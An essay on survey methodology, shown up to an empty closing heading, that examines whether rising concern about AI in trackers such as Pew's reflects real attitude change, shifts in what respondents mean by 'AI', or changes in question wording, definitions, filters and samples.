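# Measuring change in public attitudes toward AI when the meaning of "AI" changes

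## What it takes for two survey waves to be comparable

Pollsters, universities and governments have asked the public about artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade. They ask whether people are worried or hopeful about it, whether they expect it to take jobs, and how strictly they want governments to regulate it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview from the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws on a database of roughly 1,800 such questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023.

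Measuring change requires a *tracker*, a survey that repeatedly asks the public the same or similar questions. Each round is a *wave*. In Germany, the MeMo:KI project surveyed a thousand people a month between 2020 and 2024. Britain's business ministry asked about AI from 2019 to 2022, and by early 2025 the Office for National Statistics was asking every two weeks. Dreksler and colleagues found "remarkably few" trackers and knew of none in the United States, though the Pew Research Center, an American pollster, had by then been asking about concern over AI since 2021. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reports that 37% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 52% did in 2026.

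The two main designs for a tracker are the *repeated cross-section*, which draws new people for each wave, and the *panel*, which returns to the same people. Suppose worry rises from 40% to 50% in a repeated cross-section. Perhaps a tenth of the public became worried and nobody else changed, or perhaps 30% became worried while 20% stopped worrying. Only a panel can show who changed. But panel members drop out, and those who stay may follow news about AI more closely because researchers keep asking them about it. Some trackers combine the two designs by surveying a sample of a standing panel in each wave instead of every member.

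### What may have changed between 2021 and 2026

Suppose a tracking survey includes the question "How worried are you about AI?" in 2021 and again in 2026, with the same answer options and equally good samples, and more people choose "very worried" in 2026. People may have become more worried. They may also use the answer scale differently, so that the same amount of worry now leads them to choose a stronger answer. Or they may have a different *referent*, which is the thing a respondent has in mind when answering. In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, "AI" might have brought to mind a voice assistant or a robot from a film. In 2026 it might bring to mind a chatbot that writes reports. The referent can therefore change even when the question does not.

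Technological change needs to be considered separately from changes in attitude and referent, because a new system affects survey answers only once people use it or hear about it, and it can then change either one. Someone who pictures driverless taxis in both waves, and worries less because the cars have improved, has changed her attitude, whereas someone who pictured driverless taxis in 2021 and chatbots in 2026 has changed her referent. Referents can also change without any technical progress, for instance when a company starts to sell its old software as AI. And the technology can progress for years while much of the public still pictures a robot.

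Dreksler and colleagues call AI "not just one thing" and a "shape-shifting" topic. Researchers have measured attitudes toward particular systems such as facial recognition, toward whole domains such as medicine, and toward AI in general, and experts disagree about what counts as AI. Dreksler and colleagues sensibly advise keeping a core of consistent questions and rotating in new modules as issues come up, but this keeps only the wording constant. If the public has attached a new meaning to "AI", people will answer the same question with that new meaning in mind, and the results will show no sign of a break.

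Comparing survey waves requires *measurement invariance*, which means that people with the same attitude give the same answers, on average, whichever wave or group they belong to. If people in the 2021 wave and equally worried people in the 2026 wave give the same answers on average, then a difference between the waves reflects a difference in worry. If the 2026 people tend to report more worry than their equally worried 2021 counterparts, part of any measured rise comes from the way people answer. Researchers can't directly observe who is equally worried, so they need several questions and a statistical model to test for invariance.

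The definition also leaves open what the attitude is toward. People in 2021 and 2026 might use the scale in exactly the same way while the first group rates voice assistants and the second rates chatbots. The numbers would then be comparable as amounts of worry, but the worry would be about different things.

### Asch and the object of judgment

The social psychologist Solomon Asch described this problem in 1940, when he separated "a change in the object of judgment" from a change in "the judgment of the object". *Flexibility and Consistency in Evaluative Responding* (Ledgerwood, Trope and Liberman, 2010) quotes the phrase in a review of why people's evaluations sometimes hold steady and sometimes shift.

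In Asch's best-known illustration, as Cohen describes it in *Party Over Policy* (2003), students who heard that their peers disliked politicians took the word to mean corrupt or low-ranking officeholders, such as those of Tammany Hall, the New York political machine. Students who heard that their peers admired politicians thought of statesmen like Franklin D. Roosevelt. A student whose opinions of Tammany Hall and Roosevelt never changed could still rate "politicians" high or low, depending on which of them came to mind. The term "AI" covers at least as wide a range of things.

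In the 1970s, psychologists advised researchers who wanted consistent answers to define the object the same way each time. Ledgerwood and colleagues note that this fixes the object as the researcher specifies it, but people's own mental picture of it can still differ from one occasion to the next. They add that evaluations stay consistent when different examples lead to the same verdict, which is why a new referent sometimes does no harm. If people find chatbots exactly as worrying as they found voice assistants, switching from one to the other doesn't change the average. A tracking survey becomes misleading when people like the new referent more or less than the old one.

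Some theorists go further and count the setting as part of the object. On that view, people evaluate a glass of water in a desert or in a cool café, never a glass of water on its own. Taken strictly, this would make it impossible to measure any trend, since no two survey waves share a setting. A tracking survey needs a looser standard, under which the referents of "AI" in the two waves should be close enough that swapping one for the other would hardly change the answers.

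Ledgerwood and colleagues propose that people picture distant things by a few core features and nearby things in concrete detail, so judgments of nearby things vary more with the circumstances. They were not writing about AI, but if they are right, people's answers about AI may have become easier to sway as the technology moved from the remote future into the office. Answers in a 2026 wave may therefore depend more on that week's news than answers in a 2021 wave did.

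Politics can also change what people understand an object to be. Cohen gave liberal and conservative students a newspaper report on a welfare proposal. Half read about a generous program that paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, and half read about a harsh one that paid $250. The report also stated which party supported the proposal. On a seven-point scale, liberals rated it 5.46 on average when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it, and conservatives likewise followed the Republican position. Whether the program was generous or harsh had no direct effect on either group. In a later experiment, Cohen traced the party's influence to what students assumed about the policy's factual qualities and to the values they saw at stake in it. Cohen expects such effects where the object is ambiguous and the group's view seems relevant, and "AI" in a survey question is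 ambiguous. If the parties take clearly opposed sides on AI, their supporters may be answering about different things.

When the students in the same experiment rated what had shaped their opinion, they put the details of the proposal and their own philosophy of government near the top and their party's beliefs at the bottom. So asking people whether and why they have changed their minds about AI is a poor substitute for testing this directly.

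### Alpha, beta and gamma change

A second account comes from research on organizations. Consultants surveyed staff before and after programs to improve a workplace, and in 1976 Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager pointed out that the difference between the two surveys could be of three kinds. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) defines them.

*Gamma change* is a redefinition of the concept. Their example is "peer leadership", which may mean something quite different to employees after a training course that covers it. An example for AI is the respondent who rated voice assistants in 2021 and chatbots in 2026. Her worry goes up, although her opinion of voice assistants has not changed.

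*Beta change* occurs when a respondent recalibrates the scale. They understand the concept as before but rate the same behavior 2 at first and 3 later. For example, a man might take "AI" to mean police facial recognition in both 2021 and 2026. In 2021 he says he is "very worried". By 2026 he has heard other people predict human extinction and thinks "very worried" describes people like them, so he ticks "somewhat worried". The tracker records a fall in worry even though he is as worried as before.

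*Alpha change* is a real change in attitude, in which the rating changes but the respondent's concept of AI and use of the scale stay the same. For example, a woman has police facial recognition in mind in both years and uses the scale the same way, but moves from "somewhat worried" to "very worried" after reading about a wrongful arrest.

By this definition, alpha change is what remains once an analyst has ruled out the other two types. The analyst cannot identify alpha change from the answers to a single question, so even a large rise in a tracker cannot establish by itself that attitudes changed.

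Bedeian and colleagues also offer a way to detect beta change, though it does not carry over to AI. Before and after the program, employees rate each feature of their workplace twice on the same scale, once as it is and once as they would like it to be. Ratings of the actual workplace may change because the program improved it. The method assumes that the ideal stays the same, so any change in its ratings must come from how employees use the scale or understand the concept. If a person's ideal ratings before and after the program correlate well but have shifted or stretched, the scale has probably changed, and the analyst can convert the earlier ratings to the later scale. If they hardly correlate, the person may have understood the items differently, unless there were errors in the survey or the scoring.

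This method has two problems for tracking attitudes toward AI. It compares each person with her own earlier answers, so it cannot be used with a repeated cross-section. The more serious problem is the assumption about ideals, because what people would like is often what an opinion survey is trying to measure. If someone wanted AI tutors in every school in 2021 and wants none in 2026, the method would treat the difference as a fault in the measurement, even though it is the kind of change the pollster wants to find.

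### Two meanings of "attitudes changed"

Bedeian and colleagues write that after gamma change, comparing the two surveys is "virtually meaningless" unless the program was meant to redefine the concept. For example, a company may train its managers so that they all mean the same thing by "peer leadership", in which case a shift in meaning is a success. Whether a change in what a term refers to undermines a comparison therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison.

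At least two kinds of people use trends in AI attitudes. A minister who is about to put AI into public services wants to know how people feel about whatever they now call AI. If the public used to think of voice assistants and now thinks of chatbots, the minister has to deal with feelings about chatbots, so that shift is part of the change to be measured. A psychologist studying whether familiarity makes people less afraid of a technology needs to know whether they changed their minds about the same thing, and a shift in what they call AI would confound that comparison.

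A made-up example shows how much the two answers can differ. In 2021 everybody who hears "AI" thinks of voice assistants, and 20% are worried. In 2026 half still think of voice assistants, and 20% of them are worried. The other half think of chatbots, and 60% of them are worried. The tracker rises from 20% to 40%, so worry about AI has doubled, although opinion of voice assistants has not changed. Nobody in 2021 had a view of chatbots like those of 2026, so no survey could answer the psychologist's question about them.

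Presidential approval ratings track whoever is president. When a new president takes office, the series continues and may jump, but readers don't conclude that Americans changed their minds about the same person, because the president's name and the date of the change are public. There is no such date for when "AI" came to mean chatbots, and people will have adopted that meaning at different times or not at all.

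The two readings are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. Asch's students first heard that their peers disliked politicians, and then thought of bad politicians. Similarly, a person who has grown uneasy about AI may, because of that unease, think of deepfakes when a pollster calls, although she used to think of spam filters. Her new referent is then partly a result of her new attitude, so an analyst who adjusts for the referent will remove some of the real change along with the false change. This is a reason to publish the adjusted and unadjusted figures together.

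That defense does not apply to a recalibrated scale. If "very worried" means a different amount of worry in the second wave than in the first, the comparison misleads both the minister and the psychologist.

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start by checking each wave's exact question wording, answer options, preceding questions and method of finding respondents. This takes little work, and a changed question can look like any of the three kinds of change. The second step is to establish what respondents meant by "AI" in each wave. Statistical tests of invariance come after that because they rely on the pattern of answers across several questions, which can look undisturbed if every question has shifted to the new meaning together. If a particular word may be causing a problem, an experiment that randomly assigns different wordings within one sample can measure its effect directly.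 The results also help a pollster who wants to reword a question and keep the old trend. It is worth arguing about how much of a rise in concern is real only after these checks. The psychologist needs the second step, though the minister can skip it. It is also the step for which older waves are least likely to have the data, since nobody can now ask people what they had in mind in 2021.

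## Checking whether the question itself changed

For each wave of a survey, a careful pollster publishes the questionnaire, with the exact wording and programming instructions, and a *topline*, which lists the percentages for every answer. Toplines often put earlier results next to the new ones, which makes it look as if respondents answered the same question every time. Auditing a trend means checking the questionnaires to find out whether the question stayed the same.

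The auditor makes a table with one row per survey wave and a column for everything that could affect the answers: the wording, the *preamble* (a definition or introduction that comes before the question), the answer options, the *filter* (a rule that decides who gets the question), the preceding questions, the mode of interview and the sample. She then marks every cell that differs from the one above it. If nothing differs between two waves, changes in the survey cannot explain a change in the answers. If something differs, she has to work out in which direction it could have shifted the answers, and by how much at most.

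### What each column can do to the answers

Small differences in wording matter. In August 2024, Pew asked how AI would affect "the U.S." over the next 20 years, and 34% expected a negative impact, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025). In February 2026, Pew asked about the impact on "society", and 40% expected a negative one, according to its *American Trends Panel Wave 187*. The six-point difference may not reflect a change in attitudes, since people may expect different things for their country and for society at large. Pew rightly doesn't print the two figures side by side.

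Poll results depend partly on which answers the pollster offers. In June 2026, Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs and offered "not sure" as an answer, which 14% chose. The same survey's question on concern about AI had no such option, and only 1% gave no answer. If Pew added "not sure" to the concern question, the share who say they are concerned would probably fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

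A filter question changes whom a percentage describes, since 47% of people who have heard of chatbots is a smaller group than 47% of adults. Earlier questions can bring certain thoughts to mind, and a definition can do so more directly by giving an example. The mode of interview matters because people hear the options on the telephone but read them on a screen, and because some people answer a live interviewer more politely than a web form.

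### Pew's concern question, wave by wave

Pew's best-known AI question is whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew has asked this six times on its American Trends Panel, a standing panel of US adults.

In 2021, Pew worded the concern question around "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began it with a definition, describing them as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do" and giving speech and picture recognition as examples (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 99*, 2022). By December 2022, Pew had shortened the phrase to "artificial intelligence (AI)" and moved the definition to the preceding question, which covered how much people had heard or read about AI (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 119*).

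That order stayed the same for three more waves. The definition and the awareness question come directly before the concern question in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 132* (summer 2023), the August 2024 topline, and *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (June 2025). Neither appears in the questionnaire for *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (June 2026), where the concern question is the first one printed.

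The percentages below come from the topline for that last wave, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195*.

| Wave | More concerned | More excited | Name for AI in the question | Where the definition came | Interviews | Respondents | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | 37% | 18% | "artificial intelligence computer programs" | In the question itself | Online | 10,260 | ±1.6 |
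| Dec 2022 | 38% | 15% | "artificial intelligence (AI)" | In the awareness question just before | Online | 11,004 | Not printed |
| Jul–Aug 2023 | 52% | 10% | Same | Same | Online | 11,201 | Not printed |
| Aug 2024 | 51% | 11% | Same | Same | Online, some by phone | 5,410 | ±1.6 |
| Jun 2025 | 50% | 10% | Same | Same | Online, some by phone | 5,023 | ±1.6 |
| Jun 2026 | 52% | 9% | Same | No definition printed | Online, some by phone | 3,488 | ±1.8 |

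The other columns are the same for all six waves. Pew put the question to everyone in the sample and offered the same three answers each time, with "equally concerned and excited" always last and the other two in random order.

### From 37 to 38, and from 38 to 52

Concern barely moved when the wording changed but jumped when it stayed the same. Judging these changes against sampling error requires the margin of error for a *difference* between waves, which is larger than the margin for either wave. For two separate samples, it is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. Pew printed no margin in its toplines for 2022 and 2023, but both waves had slightly more respondents than 2021 and came from the same panel, so ±1.6 points is a fair guess. The margin for a difference is then √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.3 points.

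By that formula, the change from 2021 to 2022 is between a fall of about one point and a rise of about three, and the change from 2022 to 2023 is between 12 and 16 points. Pew publishes whole percentages, so rounding could add up to a point of error to either comparison. The formula also treats the two samples as unrelated, but they were not. Pew Research Center (2023) invited all 12,932 active panel members to the 2023 wave, and many of them had presumably also answered in December. Overlap usually makes estimates of change more precise, so 2.3 points is on the cautious side.

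In the table, the December 2022 and summer 2023 surveys differ only in their results and, slightly, in their number of respondents. The 14-point rise therefore did not come from a change in the wording, the definition or the kind of interview. It could still have come from a change in what people took "AI" to mean.

The rise from 37 to 38 doesn't show that the new wording had no effect, because 13 months passed between those waves and the observed change combines the effects of the rewording and of those 13 months. If "artificial intelligence (AI)" sounds less alarming than "artificial intelligence computer programs" and lowered concern by six points, while real concern grew by seven, the topline would show the same one-point rise as it would if both effects were close to zero. ChatGPT had come out less than two weeks before the December wave, so it's hard to assume that opinion was stable.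 Only a randomized wording experiment could separate the two effects, and these toplines contain none.

The share of people who were more excited than concerned did fall, from 18% to 15%. The margin of error is narrower for percentages this low, about 1.7 points for the difference, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain the fall. Either the rewording or the passing year made people less excited, but we cannot tell which from these data.

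The preceding questions changed at the same time. In 2021, just before the AI question, Pew asked half the sample whether technology has had a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on society, and asked the other half the same question about science. 65% called the effect of science mostly positive, against 48% for technology. People who have just been thinking about the harm done by technology may answer the next question more negatively. Because Pew splits its samples at random, anyone with the data file can test this part of the problem by comparing concern about AI in the two halves. A clear gap would show that the answers depend on the preceding question.

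The headline comparison still starts in 2021. SSRS, the research firm that conducts the panel interviews, repeats on its website that concern is "up from 37% in 2021". That comparison spans every change in the table. Starting in December 2022 instead makes little difference, since the rise by June 2026 is then 14 points rather than 15.

A few questions have kept the same wording since 2021. In August 2024, Pew Research Center again asked how well the people who design "artificial intelligence computer programs" take into account the views of various groups. It kept that phrase here, although it had dropped it from the concern question. The share who thought designers do this "very well" for men fell from 23% to 16%, and the share who thought so for white adults fell by the same amount. The share who answered "not at all well" for women rose from 7% to 12%. So Americans grew more critical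 on at least one subject without any change in the name for AI, though views of AI's designers are different from feelings about AI in daily life.

### The definition that disappeared

Concern was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The margin of error for that difference is about 2.4 points, so there is no clear change. But the 2025 respondents had just read that AI learns tasks such as recognizing speech or pictures, and as far as Pew's published questions show, the 2026 respondents had not. Those are fairly unthreatening examples. If they lowered concern in 2025, removing them would have raised it in 2026, and the two-point rise could mask a small real fall. The definition might also have had no effect, or the opposite one. As with 2021 and 2022, a flat trend across a change in the survey could reflect two effects that cancel out.

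This break is easy to miss. Pew Research Center's June 2026 topline has a footnote giving the 2021 wording, but none about the missing definition. The omission is understandable, because the text of the concern question has not changed since 2022. The definition was part of the question before it and disappeared when Pew dropped that question. The footnotes therefore show only one of the two breaks in the series, while the questionnaires show both.

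Published questionnaires also have gaps, because Pew often releases one survey in parts. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which published the first AI questions from the June 2026 wave in July, opens with a note that Pew was holding additional questions for later. The concern question came out in August, with a similar note directly below it. Both documents describe their contents as part of a larger survey. It is therefore worth collecting every release from a wave before judging which questions preceded another, though some of the order may remain unknown.

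Answers to another Pew question may depend on what respondents read just before it. Since December 2022, Pew has used the same wording to ask people how often they interact with AI. The share answering several times a day or more was 28% in December 2022, 22% in February 2024 and 27% in August 2024. The February sample had more than 10,000 people, so the dip is too large for sampling error, and a real drop in AI use that reversed within months seems unlikely. In December 2022 and August 2024, respondents had just read the definition of AI and answered the awareness and concern questions. The February results come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 142 Internet Topline* (2024). Pew's trend tables list no awareness or concern results for that month, so those respondents may not have seen the definition. Perhaps the definition reminds people that AI includes voice recognition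 and other tools they use every day. Nobody has shown that this caused the dip, but it is the first explanation to check.

### Telephone interviews and smaller samples

From October 2016 to June 2024, Pew ran the panel entirely online and gave tablets and data plans to people without internet at home. Since then, it has interviewed some panelists by telephone. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 4,842 people answered the June 2025 wave online and 181 by telephone, under 4% of the sample.

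The telephone respondents are too few to move the national figure far. If talking to an interviewer changed the answers of a quarter of them, all in the same direction, the total would shift by about one percentage point, or somewhat more if the weighting gives them more than their share of the sample. Telephone interviewing also cannot explain the big rise, which happened between two waves that were fully online.

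The telephone script differs slightly from the web version. In the concern question, interviewers say "artificial intelligence" without the abbreviation. In 2024 and 2025, the definition they read shortly before that question included the words "also known as AI", but in the June 2026 script, nothing printed before the question includes the abbreviation. This hardly matters when only a few dozen or a few hundred people are interviewed by telephone, but it would matter if Pew moved a large part of the panel to the telephone.

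The sample also shrank. Pew invited its whole active panel in 2023, then switched to subsamples. It drew 5,961 panelists in August 2024, of whom 5,410 responded (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2024), and 4,069 in June 2026, of whom 3,488 responded (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). The 2024 wave had about half as many respondents as the 2021 wave but the same margin of error, ±1.6 percentage points. Pew selects its subsamples to resemble the adult population, so they need less correction by weighting, which probably explains why the margin did not grow.

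In both years, only about 3% of the people Pew originally tried to recruit ended up in the results, counting everyone who refused to join or later dropped out. This gives some reason to doubt the level of any single figure. The accuracy of a trend depends on whether the missing people differ from the respondents in the same way each time, and the stable rate is mildly reassuring about that.

### Awareness and chatbot use

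Pew does point out a break in the awareness question, in a topline footnote explaining that it dropped the definition in 2026. The share of adults who had heard or read "a lot" about AI was 26% in December 2022, 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024, 47% in June 2025 and 48% in February 2026.

Awareness grew by seven points from each wave to the next while the question included the definition, and by one point after it was removed. Growth may simply have slowed, particularly as only eight months separated the last two waves. Or the definition may have helped people recognize things they had heard about, in which case the 2026 figure is too low to compare with the earlier ones. In Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues call the growth since 2022 substantial. That claim holds under either explanation, because 21 of the 22 points came while the wording was constant.

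Pew may have dropped the definition because the next question in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asks what type of AI first comes to mind, and a preamble about speech and pictures would have suggested an answer to respondents.

Chatbot use is harder to compare because both the question's wording and the group asked changed. In August 2024 Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, but only of the 4,035 respondents who had heard at least a little about chatbots. Of these, 47% said yes. In February 2026 Pew asked everyone "Do you ever use" one, and 49% said yes. The 2024 percentage excludes the 28% of adults who had heard nothing about chatbots, so comparing it with 49% misleadingly shows almost no growth. Pew instead compares 49% with the 2024 figure for all adults, which is 33%.

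The comparison still uses two different questions. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back would say yes to "Have you ever used" and probably no to "Do you ever use", so the new wording should lower the 2026 figure. Removing the filter should raise it, because in 2026 Pew also asked people who said they had heard nothing about AI chatbots, whom it had skipped in 2024. Some of them might use a chatbot that came with their phone.

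Chatbot use rose even after allowing for the changes in the question. The 2024 wording would have counted all of the 49% who reported using chatbots in 2026, because anyone who uses a chatbot has used one. The 2024 filter would have removed at most the 13% of adults who in 2026 had heard nothing about chatbots. Even if all of them were users, which is unlikely, 36% would remain, still more than the 33% in 2024. The rise on the old question may well be larger than the 16 points in the headline, but the published figures do not give its exact size.

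Gottfried and colleagues write that chatbot use is "up substantially" and mention the change of question in a footnote. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, left out that change when they reported for ABC News that 49% of adults had used chatbots before, up from 33%. The 49% comes from the new question, but they describe it as if it came from the old one. The share who have ever used a chatbot must be at least 49%, since it also includes people who tried one and stopped.

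Pew's figures for ChatGPT alone have the same break. They rose from 18% in July 2023 to 23% in early 2024 and 34% in early 2025, and each time Pew used a filter and asked, "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" For the 2026 figure of 44%, Pew showed everyone a list of chatbots and asked which ones they ever use. The near doubling from 2023 to 2025 is therefore a clean comparison, but the ten-point rise from 2025 to 2026 coincides with the change in question and filter.

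### How few questions come back

An audit can only cover questions that a pollster has repeated, and Pew has repeated few. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery*, found nine AI questions that appear in more than one of four Pew waves between November 2021 and August 2024. Two, on concern and awareness, appear in three waves. The other seven appear in only two, and six of those are the questions about whether designers consider particular groups.

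Rafe and Das's count leaves out the summer 2023 wave, which included both the concern and awareness questions, and it stops before 2025. By June 2026 Pew had asked the concern question six times, and its questions on awareness and on how often people interact with AI at least five times each. It had asked most of its other AI questions once or twice. Rafe and Das also use an awareness result from May 2023 that Pew omits from its trend table, and an auditor would want to know why.

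Their table can also mislead because of how the data file codes the answers. The average answer to the concern question barely moved, from 2.272 in 2021 to 2.274 in August 2024, although the concerned share rose from 37% to 51%. Pew codes "more excited" as 1, "more concerned" as 2 and "equally concerned and excited" as 3. Averaging these codes treats the middle position as the most worried one, so the growth in concern and the decline in mixed feelings cancel out. Before computing an average, the analyst has to recode the answers so that "equally concerned and excited" falls between the other two.

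Rafe and Das wanted to model how eight attitudes toward AI relate to each other, but concluded that they could not do so over time because six of the eight questions were asked in too few waves. The lack of repeated questions also limits tests of measurement invariance, which require the same set of questions in every wave compared.

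## Finding out what respondents mean by "AI" in each wave

Pollsters have to ask respondents what they understand by "AI", because a questionnaire shows only what was asked. They can use an open question about what "AI" brings to mind, a list to choose from, a test of which technologies count as AI, or a follow-up right after the attitude question.

### Answers in people's own words

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults for "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". Pew sorted the answers into 20 categories, plus "other" and "no answer". Chatbots came first with 29%, including people who named a brand. Robots and science fiction got 8%, images and videos 7%, and generative AI and large language models 6%. Driverless cars got less than half a percent.

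An open question has the great advantage of not suggesting answers to respondents, but the answers are hard to code. Someone who writes "ChatGPT" counts under chatbots and someone who writes "LLMs" counts under generative AI, though both may be picturing the same program. The two categories add up to 35%, or 43% with images, videos and writing included. The share of Americans who think first of generative AI could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 43%, depending on how the analyst groups the answers. Another 16% of answers fell under "other", and 8% of people gave none. A further 4% expressed a negative view of AI instead of naming a type, so it is unclear what they meant by "AI".

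Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) notes that Pew had never asked this question before, so there is no trend yet. It paraphrases the question as asking which "technology" comes to mind, but the questionnaire uses "type of artificial intelligence". A pollster who wants to repeat the question should copy the wording from the questionnaire.

Some older answers exist, though to different questions. In July 2019, Kelley, Yang and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021) and asked them to describe AI. Many wrote about computers or robots that think for themselves, learn or do human tasks. One Australian could think only of chess programs. Only 13% said they had learned about AI by using products that contain it, while 40% mentioned movies or TV shows. These answers give some idea of what "AI" meant before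 ChatGPT, but people asked to describe AI tend to give definitions, and "a machine that can think for itself" could describe either a film robot or a chatbot.

A pollster who has kept the original answers can go back and code two waves with the same categories, preferably using coders who don't know which wave an answer came from. Without the original answers, the pollster can't count how many earlier respondents fit a new category such as "AI agents".

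A newer weakness of open questions is that chatbots can answer them. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) describes a survey that asked for up to five associations with "AI" and recorded the time spent on each. The researchers designed it for people but ended up using it to measure what AI agents can do. A small, constant share of machine-written answers would do little harm to a trend. But if that share grows from wave to wave, and the machines tend to mention chatbots, the public will seem to have changed what it means by "AI" when only the mix of humans and machines has changed.

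### Answers from a list

Asking respondents to pick from a list avoids the problem of coding their answers, because they choose the category themselves. YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023) reports an August 2023 poll in which 1,000 US adult citizens chose from ten types of AI, "something else" and "not sure". In that poll, 20% picked robotic automation systems, 13% text generation tools and 10% customer support chatbots. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a March 2024 poll that offered six types to 1,073 people, of whom 21% picked robots, 19% chatbots, 12% text generation and 12% virtual personal assistants.

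Set next to Pew's figures, these seem to show chatbots pushing robots out of the public's mind within three years.

| Survey | Format | Robots | Chatbots | Text generation | Not sure or no answer | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Aug 2023 | List of ten types | 20% ("robotic automation systems") | 10% ("customer support chatbots") | 13% | 18% | 1,000, opt-in panel |
| YouGov, Mar 2024 | List of six types | 21% ("robots") | 19% ("chatbots") | 12% | 13% | 1,073, opt-in panel |
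| Pew Research Center, Feb 2026 | Own words | 8% ("robots and sci-fi") | 29% ("chatbots") | 6% ("generative AI and LLMs") | 8% | 5,119, randomly recruited panel |

The first two rows are not directly comparable because YouGov changed the wording of the chatbot option. In 2023 it was "customer support chatbots", which suggests the help window on a company's website, so a person thinking of ChatGPT might have chosen either that or "text generation tools". In 2024 she could simply choose "chatbots". The share choosing the chatbot option nearly doubled, but the chatbot and text answers combined rose by eight points, from 23% to 31%. Robots were the top answer in 2023 only because YouGov had split the chatbot and text answers into two options.

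Even the eight-point gain may not reflect a change in what people associate with AI. By March 2024, YouGov had dropped voice recognition, autonomous vehicles, content recommendation and translation from the answer options, which 13% of respondents had chosen in total in 2023. "Not sure" also fell by five points, so the remaining answers gained 18 points overall. Virtual assistants and image generation were among those that rose, while the share choosing robots did not change.

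The 2023 question also referred back to an earlier answer, asking which option "comes closest to the type of AI you said first comes to mind". According to the published tables, the earlier question was "How would you define artificial intelligence (AI)?", but YouGov's article about the poll describes an open question about what first comes to mind. If the tables are right, many people had to match the list to something they had never said. YouGov also reports that chatbots, robots and virtual assistants were the most common themes in an AI-assisted analysis of the open answers.

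Between 2024 and 2026, the question format and the sampling method also changed. A list reminds people of things they would not have thought of unprompted, so more people should choose "robots" from a list than name them in answer to an open question. YouGov draws its samples from people who signed up for its panel, whereas Pew recruits its panel from random samples of addresses. The fall from 21% to 8% is far too large to be sampling error, but nobody knows how many people would have picked "robots" from a list in 2026. To find out, pollsters could give YouGov's old list to a random half of a new sample and Pew's open question to the other half.

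The list is more useful for comparing people within one wave. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 21% of adults under 30 thought first of text generation, compared with 5% of those over 65. Among people with family incomes above $100,000 the figure was 25%, compared with 5% of those below $50,000. So people in the same wave are answering about different things, which can distort a comparison between young and old just as it can distort one between 2021 and 2026.

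### Series that kept their wording

Two projects repeated a question word for word. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs a tracker that asks online respondents who have heard of AI for "one word that best represents how you feel" about it. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) reports that 228 people answered "robot" in the summer of 2022, 151 in August 2023 and 103 in the summer of 2024. The series is unusually valuable because its first wave came before ChatGPT.

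The raw counts have to be converted to shares before the waves can be compared. The report on the second wave of *Public attitudes to data and AI* gives a base of 3,838, which is everyone online who had heard of AI. The 2024 base is 3,225 and includes only those who left a valid answer. On these bases, the share for "robot" fell from 5.9% to 3.2%. If the 2024 base also included everyone who had heard of AI, which was 96% of 4,947 people, the 2024 figure would be 2.2%. The share fell by about half or more on either base.

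But the question asked for a one-word feeling, and "robot" doesn't describe a feeling. Over the same two years, "scary" rose from 292 mentions to 444 and "worried" from 171 to 289. Someone who still pictured a robot in 2024 but had become frightened of it might well have typed "scary", so mentions of "robot" could have fallen even if people still meant the same thing by "AI". DSIT suggests that people have possibly moved on from sensational ideas of AI to more realistic ones. That is a reasonable guess, but the growth of "scary" could also explain at least some of the fall.

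The other series suggests the opposite about robots. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked about a thousand Americans a month, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" They recruited respondents through Prolific in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. To keep out machine-written answers, they blocked pasting and removed 276 responses that were too similar to ChatGPT's, which left 11,790. They used a clustering algorithm and their own judgment to sort most of the metaphors into 20 groups.

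Over the 12 months, comparisons of AI with a computer became less common, with a correlation of −0.92 between their monthly share and time. Comparisons with search engines also became less common (about −0.6), while those with assistants (0.6), robots (0.7), friends (0.75) and teachers (0.75) became more common. These correlations measure how steadily each share rose or fell, so even a small change can produce a strong correlation. By a separate measure, the proportion of metaphors that treated AI as human-like grew by 34%.

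More mentions of robots in an American survey series and fewer in a British one need not be a contradiction, because the word "robot" in a coding scheme can mean a machine from a film in one survey and a chatbot in another. One respondent in Cheng and colleagues' study said that AI is "like a robot that can learn over time". Someone thinking of ChatGPT could sensibly say the same, and the respondent was probably comparing software to a robot.

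Respondents probably now think of chatbots more often, and film robots less often, when asked about "AI". Robots became a less common answer in the one series that began before ChatGPT, and chatbots came well ahead in Pew's open question. No published series measures how many people switched from one meaning to the other, or when.

It is also hard to tell from the metaphors whether a referent shapes an attitude or results from it. Cheng and colleagues report that people who called AI a thief trusted it less, but people who already distrusted AI may have been more likely to call it a thief.

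### Which technologies people count as AI

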